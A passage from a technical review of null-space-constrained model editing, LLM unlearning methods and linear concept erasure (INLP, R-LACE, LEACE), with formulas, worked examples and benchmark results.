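On Llama 3 and Qwen3, AlphaEdit's fixed projection broke down earlier than MEMIT's plain penalty when both methods accounted for past edits. BetaEdit kept working but did not protect neighbouring facts. After 10,000 edits, specificity on Llama 3 was 10.2%, down from 21.8% before editing. Removing either of BetaEdit's two changes reduced efficacy on Llama 3 to zero by 5,000 edits.

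### Updating the free directions

Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, update the projection after every batch of edits. They take the part of the new keys that lies in the free directions, PK₁, put its main directions into a matrix Q, and remove them:

P_new = P − QQᵀ.

Later edits must then avoid the directions that earlier edits used. In the worked example, the first edit uses the third direction, so P becomes zero and no further edit is possible. Real layers have more directions available, but keys in Llama 3 have only 14,336 entries, so 10,000 edits with independent keys could use up most of the space. EvoEdit discards the weakest directions of PK₁, which leaves more directions for later edits but makes the protection approximate.

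Lyu and colleagues prove that a version of EvoEdit that discards nothing gives exact protection. But if K₀K₀ᵀ has full rank, the exact projection is zero and permits no edits, so the case for EvoEdit depends on its experiments. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, EvoEdit had 98.3% efficacy and 63.9% specificity, compared with 66.8% and 51.8% for AlphaEdit. When the researchers retested the first 100 facts after 2,000 single edits, accuracy on the original prompts had dropped by 53% with AlphaEdit and by 2% with EvoEdit.

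LOKI avoids K₀ and instead uses the null space of the weight matrix W, the input directions for which W gives zero output. These always exist because W has more columns than rows. LOKI therefore doesn't need the preserved keys' statistics, which took Eskandar and colleagues about 56 hours to collect on one graphics card for Llama 3. They argue that any direction training never used lies in the null space of W. But existing keys can also have components in that null space, and an edit there would change their outputs. LOKI therefore gives no exact guarantee either, although it improved average accuracy by up to 14% in their tests.

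### The independent reproduction

In June 2026, Suresh and Hariharan reran the original AlphaEdit experiments with the released code and reproduced the main scores. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, Llama 3 scored 99.3% on efficacy, 93.4% on generalisation and 69.0% on specificity, all within about a point of the original results.

The scores for generated text did not match the original results. Fluency was 8–15% lower, and consistency, which measures whether text about the edited subject fits the new fact, was 3.4 on Llama 3 instead of 32.4. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely fault in the code that generates text from several prompts at once. Replacing that code brought the unedited model's consistency closer to the original figure, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the editing or a remaining fault in the code was the cause. If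 editing was the cause, a model can pass all three main tests and still be unable to write coherently.

Suresh and Hariharan also continued to 10,000 edits and concluded that AlphaEdit is stable up to 3,000 and declines after about 5,000. The decline is better supported than exactly where it starts. At 5,000 edits, CounterFact efficacy was between 48% and 49% in all four models, about what guessing between two answers would give. By 10,000 edits it had risen to 97.8% in GPT-J and 69.4% in Llama 3. It is hard to see why further edits would restore earlier ones, and Suresh and Hariharan say that GPT-J's recovery could be an evaluation error. However, Liu and colleagues measured 95.9% for GPT-J at 5,000 edits on their stricter test. The 10,000-edit result for Llama 3 is better supported because Lyu and colleagues found a similar figure.

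Llama 3's general abilities also declined. BoolQ tests reading comprehension with yes-or-no questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most sensible continuation of a text. XSTest checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Edits to Llama 3 | BoolQ | HellaSwag | XSTest | MMLU |
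|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 3,000 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 5,000 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 6,000 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A limit of 3,000 edits is too high for some models. The MMLU score of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after 1,000 edits. By 2,000 edits, its BoolQ score had fallen from 0.58 to 0.07, even though CounterFact efficacy was 97.5%. GPT-J's scores changed less, but several started low.

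AlphaEdit transferred unevenly to newer models. Efficacy was 99.8% on Qwen2.5 3B and 91.7% on Llama 3.2 1B, but only 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma 2. The Phi-3 result may be weak evidence about AlphaEdit. Before any edit, Phi-3 assigned almost equal, tiny probabilities to "Paris" and "Berlin" as the capital of France, so the test could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the hidden representation. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that this interferes with both the new value and the protection of old knowledge. Interference with the new value is plausible, because AlphaEdit computes its change without accounting for the rescaling. Rescaling can affect old knowledge only if the edit already leaks, because if an edit leaves the block's output exactly the same, the rescaled output is the same too.

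### Merging edits made separately

*FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) studies the case where organisations, such as hospitals, edit copies of the same model separately and then merge the changes. It first combines AlphaEdit with CollabEdit, an existing merging method that multiplies each organisation's weight change by a matrix Mᵢ and adds up the results.

Each AlphaEdit change has the form DᵢP, so it has no effect on a preserved key k if Pk = 0. After merging, the change acts on k as DᵢPMᵢk, and Mᵢ can give k a component in a free direction before P acts on it. In the worked example, if Mᵢ turns the preserved key (1, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 0.1), a tenth of the edit is added to that key's output.

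Sugawara and Okada divided 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL among ten simulated organisations. Merging the organisations' edits lowered efficacy from 97.1% to 79.7% and specificity from 64.4% to 60.2%, compared with making all the edits in one place. About 14% of the merged change, measured by size, lay outside the approximate null space. Efficacy fell because CollabEdit's weights cancel the scaling in MEMIT's formula but not in AlphaEdit's. Simple averaging kept the merged change inside the null space but made each edit a tenth as strong, and efficacy fell to 31.2%.

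Their repair uses weights that match AlphaEdit:

Δ = [Σ Δᵢ(PAᵢP + βI)](Σ PAᵢP + βI)⁻¹.

Here Aᵢ summarises organisation i's edited keys, and β corresponds to λ in AlphaEdit's formula. The factor after each Δᵢ undoes that organisation's scaling, and the final inverse applies the scaling that a single editor with all the facts would use. If all organisations compute their keys from the same model state, the result is identical to central editing. In the five-layer test, edits to earlier layers changed the keys in later layers, and the method reached 94.7% efficacy and 66.4% specificity. With only one edited layer, efficacy was within 0.1 points of central editing.

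Merging this way does not remove the leakage that AlphaEdit already has. It also does not guarantee privacy, because an organisation that contributes only a few edits may reveal the directions of its keys. The experiments used only models with about 1.5 billion weights.

### Unrealistic tests

Most of these results depend on tests that are easier than ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct a model's mistakes. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. When Llama 2 had to answer normally, the average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

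They identified four problems with the usual approach:

- Testers use the same prompt for the edit and the test, without the instructions that normally surround a question.
- They feed the model the correct answer one token at a time, a practice called teacher forcing, so an early mistake cannot affect the rest.
- They cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything wrong that follows.
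- They give credit for partly correct answers.

Teacher forcing and the cut-off inflated the results most. For example, the answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" is "Horacio Coppola". Teacher forcing gives the model "Horacio" before it predicts the surname, even if it would have started with another name.

The 38.5% average understates how well methods that change existing weights did, because it includes 1.2% for GRACE and 21.6% for WISE, which store edits in added components. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, still far below their usual results. With 1,000 edits in sequence, the average fell to about 10%. The six methods did not include AlphaEdit, but a later study by some of the same researchers ran the more realistic test on it. Its efficacy was 64.5% after 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, compared with the 94.5% that Fang and colleagues had reported after 2,000 edits.

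### Fine-tuning as a competitor

That later study, *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* by Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), also questions whether editing needs specialised methods. Editing papers usually present fine-tuning as a weak baseline, but they train the model on one fact until it learns it, then move on to the next, so later facts overwrite earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole dataset several times in small batches. Changing only the order of training, so that the model saw all 1,000 zsRE facts repeatedly, raised one fine-tuning method's efficacy on Llama 3 from 75.3% to 99.7%. Training in batches then reduced the damage to general abilities.

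Their method, LocFT-BF, combines this procedure with training only a small part of the model, such as one feed-forward matrix in Llama 3. These are the results after 3,000 zsRE edits, with general ability averaged over five tasks:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | General ability (unedited) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 (57.3) |
| | LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 (57.3) |
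| Mistral 7B | AlphaEdit | 3.3% | 3.0% | 15.1 (44.8) |
| | LocFT-BF | 98.9% | 49.6% | 42.7 (44.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaEdit | 2.7% | 2.3% | 16.3 (58.5) |
| | LocFT-BF | 98.9% | 74.4% | 59.1 (58.5) |

The comparison on Llama 3 is the most informative, because AlphaEdit's near-total failure on Qwen2.5 may partly reflect its settings. Lyu and colleagues obtained 99.7% efficacy with AlphaEdit on the same Qwen2.5 model after 2,000 zsRE edits, using the conventional test. On CounterFact with Llama 3, AlphaEdit generalised better than LocFT-BF, at 39.9% compared with 33.2%. But LocFT-BF was much faster, and it worked at a scale rarely tested in editing studies. After 100,000 zsRE edits to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, efficacy was 99.8% and general ability had fallen only from 64.8 to 62.5.

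The two methods solve somewhat different problems. LocFT-BF trains on all the facts together, whereas AlphaEdit can add a new batch without revisiting the old ones. For a continuing stream of edits, Yang and colleagues propose adding each new fact to the collection and fine-tuning again, which requires keeping every earlier fact. Their main comparison also does not test neighbouring facts, which plain fine-tuning damaged most in the earlier experiments on GPT-J.

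## Can null-space constraints be used to remove knowledge?

A null-space constraint can limit the damage that forgetting does to other knowledge, but it cannot remove what the forget set and the retain set share. When editing facts, the developer takes the protected directions from a general sample of text. When removing knowledge, the developer takes them from the retain set and restricts the forgetting update to directions outside them. Removal also needs a new kind of target, because deciding to remove a fact doesn't determine what should replace it.

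### Forgetting outside the protected directions

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* introduces a method called UUE that leaves the model's own weights alone. UUE adds a square matrix U, called an adapter, after the feed-forward block in several middle layers. If the block's output is h, the adapter passes on Uh. U starts as the identity matrix, so at first it changes nothing. The developer then calculates a change E to U in four steps:

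1. **Record the outputs.** The developer runs both sets through the model and stores the block's output for every token. The retain outputs become the columns of H_R, and the forget outputs the columns of H_F.
2. **Find the permitted directions.** These are the eigenvectors of H_RH_Rᵀ with eigenvalues below a threshold γ, set to 0.01. They give a projection matrix N, just as the preserved keys do in AlphaEdit.
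3. **Choose a target.** For each forget token, gradient descent finds an addition to h that makes the original answer more likely. The sum, a, is an exaggerated version of what the model knows, and the target is its opposite, −a.
4. **Solve for the change.** With the vectors a as the columns of A_F, the best E minimises

‖(U + E)H_F + A_F‖² + λ‖E‖², with E = EN.

The solution is

E = −(UH_F + A_F)H_FᵀN(H_FH_FᵀN + λI)⁻¹.

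The third step avoids the main fault of gradient ascent, which pushes an output as far as possible from a and so has no end point. The step instead aims for −a, a definite target that does not require any particular reply from the model.

The protection is approximate, as in AlphaEdit. Every permitted direction has an eigenvalue below γ, so

‖EH_R‖ ≤ √γ ‖E‖.

With γ = 0.01, the retain outputs shift by at most a tenth of the size of E. In a test on TOFU with Phi-1.5, results changed little over a hundredfold range of γ. Raising it to 0.1 lowered model utility from 0.520 to 0.504 without improving forgetting, and lowering it to 0.001 slightly weakened forgetting. However, each eigenvalue is a sum over all the retain tokens, so a threshold that suits one retain set may leave too few free directions with a larger one.

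### The limit set by overlap

AlphaEdit cannot edit a key that lies wholly within the protected directions, and the same limit applies to forgetting. Any permitted update E satisfies E = EN, so it changes the forget outputs by E(NH_F). If NH_F is zero, no permitted update can change those outputs.

Suppose the retain set has the single output r = (1, 0), so only the second direction is free. The forget output is f = (0.8, 0.6), which overlaps with r but has a component s = 0.6 in the free direction. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the target be −f. The best permitted update leaves r unchanged and moves f towards its target by the fraction

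s²/(s² + λ).

The table shows how this fraction shrinks as the overlap grows, with λ = 0.1.

| Forget output | Free component s | Distance covered towards the target |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 91% |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | 78% |
| (0.995, 0.1) | 0.1 | 9% |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0% |

A smaller λ allows more forgetting but requires a larger update. Reversing (0.995, 0.1) takes a shift of length 2, produced through a component of only 0.1, so E must have size 20. If the retain set also includes an output whose component in the free direction is just under 0.1, small enough to pass the threshold, that output would shift by almost 2. The limit on damage is therefore useful only while E is small, and heavy overlap forces E to be large.

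Lizzo and Heck had a similar problem when they tried to remove arithmetic while protecting word problems. Shrinking the retain set would free more directions but also leave more knowledge unprotected. In the TOFU tests of UUE, using far fewer Wikipedia samples lowered utility and hardly changed forgetting, which suggests overlap was not the main obstacle there.

UUE's forgetting was still incomplete. When it was used to remove 1% of the TOFU authors from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the model's Rouge-L score fell from 0.952 to 0.456 on the forgotten authors and from 0.982 to 0.911 on the retained ones. A model that never learned the forgotten authors scored 0.397 and 0.989. Forget quality, as a plain p-value, was 0.027, the best of the methods compared. For 5% of the authors, it was about 0.00000004, so a statistical test could easily distinguish the edited model from one that had never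 seen them.

On Phi-1.5, Rouge-L for the forgotten authors fell to 0.318, well below the 0.438 of a model that never learned about them. Some replies were broken, such as "I can't reliably the birthplace," so part of the low score comes from damaged text rather than missing knowledge.

### Training a safe reply

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, do specify what the model should say. Before training, another language model writes a safe reply to each forget question, which names the kind of protected information and then declines to give it. Their method, NSRU, teaches these replies with LoRA and confines the update to

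ΔW = cBAP⊥.

Here c is a fixed scaling factor, and P⊥ removes the main retain directions from the input before it reaches the LoRA matrices. The loss has three terms:

L = L_safe + λ_f L_undesired + λ_r L_ret.

The first term makes the safe reply more likely, the second makes the original answer less likely, and the third preserves answers to the retain questions.

UUE permits changes only in directions that the retain set hardly uses. NSRU protects only the directions that the retain set uses most, at most 128 of the 4,096 in each edited attention layer. This leaves much more room for forgetting but gives weaker protection. When Ju and colleagues removed the projection in a TOFU test, Rouge-L on the retained authors fell from 0.963 to 0.902. When they instead removed the retaining loss, an ordinary loss term, it fell to 0.297. The projection therefore helped preserve knowledge, but much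 less than the retaining loss did.

Both methods were tested on WMDP with Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights. Guessing would score 25% on WMDP. Both comparisons include RMU, which scrambles the forget set's representations.

| Experiments | Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UUE | Original | 64.5% | 44.5% | 60.8% |
| | RMU | 40.9% | 30.4% | 42.4% |
| | UUE | 37.0% | 33.8% | 48.7% |
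| NSRU | Original | 63.6% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| | RMU | 24.7% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| | NSRU | 27.3% | 27.7% | 56.5% (biology), 57.5% (cyber) |

NSRU reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to near chance and lost about a point or less on MMLU, while UUE left more hazardous knowledge and lost 12 points. These results are not directly comparable, because the UUE tests concentrated on MMLU topics close to the hazardous ones, where damage is most likely. RMU's MMLU score also differed by 19 points between the two sets of experiments, so a method's settings can matter as much as its design. When Ju and colleagues tested NSRU separately on subjects close to the hazardous ones, accuracy fell from 64.9% to 63.9% for biology and from 55.3% to 52.3% for cyber. Prompts designed to get round the unlearning raised the WMDP scores only to 26.6% and 29.5%.

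On TOFU, NSRU made Llama 3.1 forget 5% of the fictitious authors. Extraction strength fell from 0.957 to zero, while model utility rose from 0.626 to 0.686. Forget quality was only about 0.000001, partly because the chosen target was to treat questions about these authors as sensitive, which a model that had never heard of them would have no reason to do.

### Repeated deletion requests

Deletion requests arrive over time, and each round of unlearning can disturb the earlier ones. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, address this with a method called COP, which protects earlier forget sets instead of the retain set. After each request, it stores the main directions of the forget set's inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix V. During later requests, it replaces each gradient G with

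G(I − VVᵀ),

so that training no longer changes how the layer responds to those inputs.

Material that the model has already forgotten still needs protection, because a later update could restore it, or suppress it more than necessary and damage other abilities. COP also projects the gradient of the retaining loss, because training that repairs utility could restore forgotten text.

COP works with any unlearning method that uses gradients. Belieni and colleagues made the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 forget ten TOFU authors in five requests, each covering two authors. Before unlearning, extraction strength for those ten was 0.73 and model utility was 0.599. SimNPO is a simpler variant of NPO.

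| Unlearning method | Extraction strength, without → with COP | Model utility, without → with COP |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 → 0.07 | 0.159 → 0.461 |
| NPO | 0.08 → 0.05 | 0.496 → 0.532 |
| SimNPO | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.463 → 0.517 |
| Training to refuse | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.037 → 0.465 |

COP preserved more utility with all four methods and had little effect on forgetting. It helped most where the model had collapsed without it. Results were less consistent on RWKU, a benchmark of real people whom models learn about in pre-training. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, COP raised final utility from 0.620 to 0.720 for SimNPO but only from 0.603 to 0.605 for NPO, though NPO also forgot more with it. These utility scores are inflated for all the methods, since the unedited model scored only 0.497 and the retaining loss trains on some of the questions used to measure utility.

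Overlap between forget sets limits COP too. If a new forget set uses the same directions as an earlier one, the projected gradient is zero and the layer cannot change. The free space also shrinks with every request. COP stored up to 256 directions per layer for each request, so eight requests could use up a layer with 2,048 inputs, the width of the smaller Llama model. Storing fewer directions leaves more room but weakens the protection.

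Belieni and colleagues prove that a protected example's output stays exactly the same if the stored directions cover all its inputs and every weight that changes satisfies the constraint. Their experiments only approximate these conditions, because COP discards weaker directions and the optimiser rescales each update after the projection. They also used one random seed and did not test relearning.

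### Removing the old output

UUE, NSRU and COP all restrict the input directions that a change may use. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, restrict the output instead. They multiply the second feed-forward matrix W on the left:

W_new = PDW.

If the columns of M_f are the layer's original outputs for the facts to forget, P removes every direction that those outputs use. The new outputs then have no component along the old ones. With that fixed, the method chooses D to minimise

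‖PDWK_f − M_n‖² + ‖PDWK₀ − M₀‖² + ‖DW − W‖².

The first term moves the outputs for the forget keys K_f towards a neutral output M_n, such as the one that makes the model stop generating text. The second keeps the outputs M₀ for the preserved keys K₀, and the third keeps the change small.

P affects every input, so overlap between forgotten and retained facts now harms retained knowledge instead of preventing forgetting. Suppose the old output for a forgotten fact is (0.8, 0.6) and the output for a retained fact is (1, 0). The edited layer can only produce multiples of (0.6, −0.8), and the closest of these to (1, 0) is (0.36, −0.48), which is 0.8 away. A few facts occupy only a small share of a layer's thousands of directions, so Lin and colleagues recommend this version for small forget sets. For larger sets, they add a change confined to the null space of K₀ and penalise similarity to the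 old outputs.

ZeroUnlearn, applied to 50 CounterFact facts in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, reduced the score for still giving the original answer from 14.4% to zero. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 12.8% to 9.4%, and perplexity stayed at 11.2. AlphaEdit reduced the original-answer score to 0.6% and kept accuracy on neighbouring facts at 12.5%, arguably a better balance between removing the target facts and preserving others. The low starting score means that the model did not know most of the target facts before the edit.

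Forgetting was much weaker on other tests. The score for the original answer fell only from 30.6% to 25.4% on zsRE with the same model, and from 39.7% to 35.7% on the first level of RWKU with Llama 3.2. Removing a layer's old output does not remove the fact if other parts of the model also store it. On zsRE with Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 36.0% after the projection without the neutral target and 32.7% after the full method.

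### Choosing directions by topic

A subspace built from all the retain outputs does not show which directions represent which topic. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) choose directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden representation as a combination of a few features from a large set. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable topic.

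The SSPU method first selects features that respond much less to the retain set than to the forget set, then ranks them by how strongly they respond to the forget set. The directions of the top features form a "relevant" subspace, and those of the features that respond least to the forget set form an "irrelevant" one. Training pushes the model's representations of the forget set towards a random vector in the irrelevant subspace and keeps its representations of the retain set where they were. A penalty discourages weight changes outside the relevant subspace.

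SSPU therefore steers changes towards directions used for the unwanted topic, while UUE steers them away from directions used for retained knowledge. SSPU's two subspaces can overlap, since the method makes directions perpendicular within each subspace but not between them. Because SSPU uses a penalty instead of a strict projection, this overlap does not make forgetting impossible, but nothing guarantees that retained outputs stay the same.

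Wang and colleagues tested SSPU on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with the cybersecurity questions in WMDP. They checked whether the model kept its other abilities with a truthfulness test, school maths problems and MMLU. SSPU reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions by 3.22% compared with RMU, the strongest alternative, and by 2.83% when prompts were designed to bypass the unlearning. These gains are modest for a method that needs a trained sparse autoencoder for the model.

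### Does a refusal count as removal?

Any fact editor can unlearn by replacing the old answer with "I don't know", if a refusal counts as removal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Editing as Unlearning* that it does, because an unlearned model should behave as if it had never seen the data, and a well-trained chatbot in that position would admit ignorance. A clear refusal is also more useful than the random words that some unlearning methods produce.

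Editors were compared with standard unlearning methods on Llama 2. In one test, the methods had to remove 40 real-world facts learned in pre-training, and in the other, 20 facts about invented contracts learned in fine-tuning. The scores are Rouge-1, which measures how many of the correct answer's words appear in the reply. WISE is an editor that stores its edits in a separate memory. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, and DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer.

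| Method | Real-world facts: forget set | Real-world facts: retain set | Invented contracts: forget set | Invented contracts: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |

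AlphaEdit gave the best balance on real-world facts, where the unedited model scored 0.82. It was also the most robust to rewording, which raised its forget score to only 0.14, compared with 0.42 for gradient difference. On the invented contracts, however, AlphaEdit damaged most of what the model should have kept. One likely reason is that its preserved keys come from Wikipedia, which contains nothing like those contracts. This supports building the protected subspace from the retain set.

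MEMIT destroyed the model in both tests, but a simple change made it competitive. Many questions can share one refusal, so Li and colleagues joined five questions together and edited them as one. On 80 real-world facts, MEMIT then reached a combined score of 1.632 out of 2, almost the same as AlphaEdit's 1.636 and above gradient difference's 1.596.

These scores measure the model's replies to questions, which refusal training changes directly. Ju and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the knowledge can remain. They trained a model on safe replies without penalising the original answers. The model then declined to answer, in replies that closely matched the safe text, but it could still complete most of the original answer when given a short opening. Its extraction strength was 0.83, compared with 0.96 before unlearning.

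Belieni and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. After one deletion request to the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2, refusal training had removed more than NPO as judged by the overlap between the model's replies and the original answers (0.06 compared with 0.36). But it had removed less as judged by extraction strength (0.24 compared with 0.07).

A refusal on its own is therefore better described as suppression. A model that has lost the knowledge can still sensibly refuse. NSRU's zero extraction strength suggests such a loss, although a failed extraction test does not prove that nothing remains. Avoiding refusals does not guarantee removal either. UUE prescribes no reply, but its change sits in a separate adapter, and anyone who can delete the adapter gets the original model back. Before releasing a downloadable model, the developer would at least have to multiply U into the block's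 own weights.

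## How is a concept erased from a model's internal representations?

A concept eraser acts on every vector that passes through a layer, whereas a fact edit should affect only a few inputs. If a developer erases gender, for example, a classifier should no longer be able to predict a person's gender from the model's representation of their biography.

Most of the theory concerns linear classifiers, which base their predictions on a score w · x + b, where x is the representation. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) calls a set of representations linearly guarded if no linear classifier can predict the concept from them more accurately than always guessing the concept's most common value would.

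Researchers had already tried removing directions based on hand-picked word pairs, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", but this removes little of the concept. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) removed up to ten such directions in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, and a classifier could still predict the gender associated with a word about as well as before.

### Iterative null-space projection

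*Null It Out* introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which learns the directions from labelled data. It repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept. Its weights w give the direction it relies on.
2. Remove that direction from every representation, replacing x with x − ((w · x)/(w · w)) w.

After the second step, w · x is zero for every representation x, so the classifier can no longer detect the concept. A new classifier can often detect it along another direction, so the process repeats until no classifier does better than guessing.

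*LEACE* uses four points to show why erasing a concept can take several rounds. Group A contains (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and group B contains (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The second coordinate minus the first is 1 for both points in group A and −1 for both in group B, so a classifier with weights (−1, 1) separates the groups perfectly.

Removing that direction moves all four points onto the diagonal line where the two coordinates are equal. Group A's points land at (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and group B's at (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). Group A still has the higher average, so a second classifier can partly tell the groups apart. Another round would remove the diagonal as well and move every point to (0, 0), leaving no information.

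Real representations have hundreds of dimensions or more, so INLP can run for many rounds. The original test used word vectors from GloVe, a system that gives each word a fixed vector. A linear classifier distinguished male-associated words from female-associated ones with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds.

### R-LACE: removing one direction

INLP removes the direction that best predicts the concept, which is not necessarily the one whose removal does most to prevent prediction. R-LACE, the method in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searches for the second kind of direction. It sets a projection P against a classifier with weights θ:

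min over θ, max over P of Σ ℓ(yₙ, θ · Pxₙ).

Here yₙ is the concept label for example n, and ℓ is the classifier's loss. The classifier is trained to minimize the loss, while the projection, which may remove only a fixed number of directions, is chosen to maximize it.

Projection matrices are hard to search directly because the average of two of them is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set that includes these averages. It alternates between improving the classifier and the projection.

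Ravfogel and colleagues compared the two methods on short online biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and profession. They took the representations from BERT, an early language model, and compressed them to 300 dimensions.

| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
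| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| Guessing the largest group | – | 53.5% | 30.0% |

R-LACE erased gender by removing one direction, while INLP had to remove about a hundred, and R-LACE preserved far more information about professions. The same study shows why erasure needs to be tested with a new classifier. Researchers often erase a concept by training the model to make a classifier fail while that classifier is also being trained. In the study, this reduced the classifier's accuracy almost to chance, but a new classifier then recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy.

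*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) uses an even simpler method, which removes only the direction between the two groups' averages. This single projection kept linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

### LEACE: the exact condition

*LEACE* explains why one direction can be enough. Let z be a list of labels with a 1 for the group an example belongs to and 0 for the others. The cross-covariance matrix Σ_xz records how each coordinate of the representation varies with each label. Its entries are

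Cov(xᵢ, zⱼ) = pⱼ(mean of xᵢ in group j − overall mean of xᵢ),

where pⱼ is the share of examples in group j. The matrix is therefore zero exactly when all the groups have the same average representation. *LEACE* proves that this is also exactly when the representations are linearly guarded.

The proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average point. Common training losses are convex, meaning they curve upwards, so the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the average score. If every group has the same average point, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the representation, but some linear classifier can if the averages differ.

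Now suppose an eraser replaces x with Px + b. The new cross-covariance is PΣ_xz, because adding a constant b has no effect on it. The eraser therefore works against linear classifiers exactly when

PΣ_xz = 0.

Many matrices satisfy this condition, including one that sets everything to zero. LEACE chooses the one that moves the representations least, measured by the average squared distance between x and Px + b. The solution is

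r(x) = x − A⁺QA(x − μ).

Here μ is the average representation. The matrix A whitens the data, which means it rescales them to vary equally in every direction, and A⁺ reverses the rescaling. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of AΣ_xz, which contains the directions linked to the concept after whitening. The formula therefore subtracts the part of x that is linearly related to the concept. A developer needs labels to calculate the matrices but not to apply them to new text.

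With two groups, the formula is simpler. Let δ be the difference between the group averages, and Σ the covariance matrix of the representations, which must be invertible. Then

r(x) = x − δ (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

LEACE's projection has the same form as ROME's edit. ROME's formula gives this projection when the matrix to edit is the identity, the key is δ, the new value is zero, and Σ replaces ROME's C. Both methods map one direction to a chosen output while changing the outputs for typical vectors as little as possible.

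### Why the best projection is oblique

In the four-point example, the average of group A is (0, 1) and that of group B is (0, −1), so δ is (0, 2). The covariance matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Putting these into the formula gives

r(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₁).

LEACE keeps the first coordinate and copies it into the second. An orthogonal projection that removes the direction δ would set the second coordinate to zero instead.

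| Original point | Group | After one INLP round | Orthogonal projection along δ | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | A | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | A | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | B | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, −2) | B | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared movement | | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The single INLP round moves the points least but leaves the groups with different averages. LEACE and the orthogonal projection both make the groups identical, and LEACE does so with half the squared movement.

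An orthogonal projection moves each point at a right angle to the line or plane where it lands. The condition PΣ_xz = 0 fixes only the direction to collapse, which is vertical here, so the points can land on any line that isn't vertical. Because the two coordinates are correlated, the first helps predict the second, which makes the diagonal a better target than the horizontal axis. A projection like this one, which moves points onto a line at an angle other than a right angle, is called oblique. The best projection is orthogonal only in special cases, such as when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

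An oblique projection can make some vectors longer. When applied at every layer, LEACE's projection occasionally made the representations grow until the model produced no valid output. LEACE fixes this by mixing in just enough of the orthogonal projection to stop the overall variance from growing. The mixture still erases the concept because both projections satisfy the condition for erasure, and so does any weighted average of them.

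### Tests on language models

On the BERT biographies, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to the level of guessing, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The difference between genders in how often the profession classifier recognised members of a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the erased representations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

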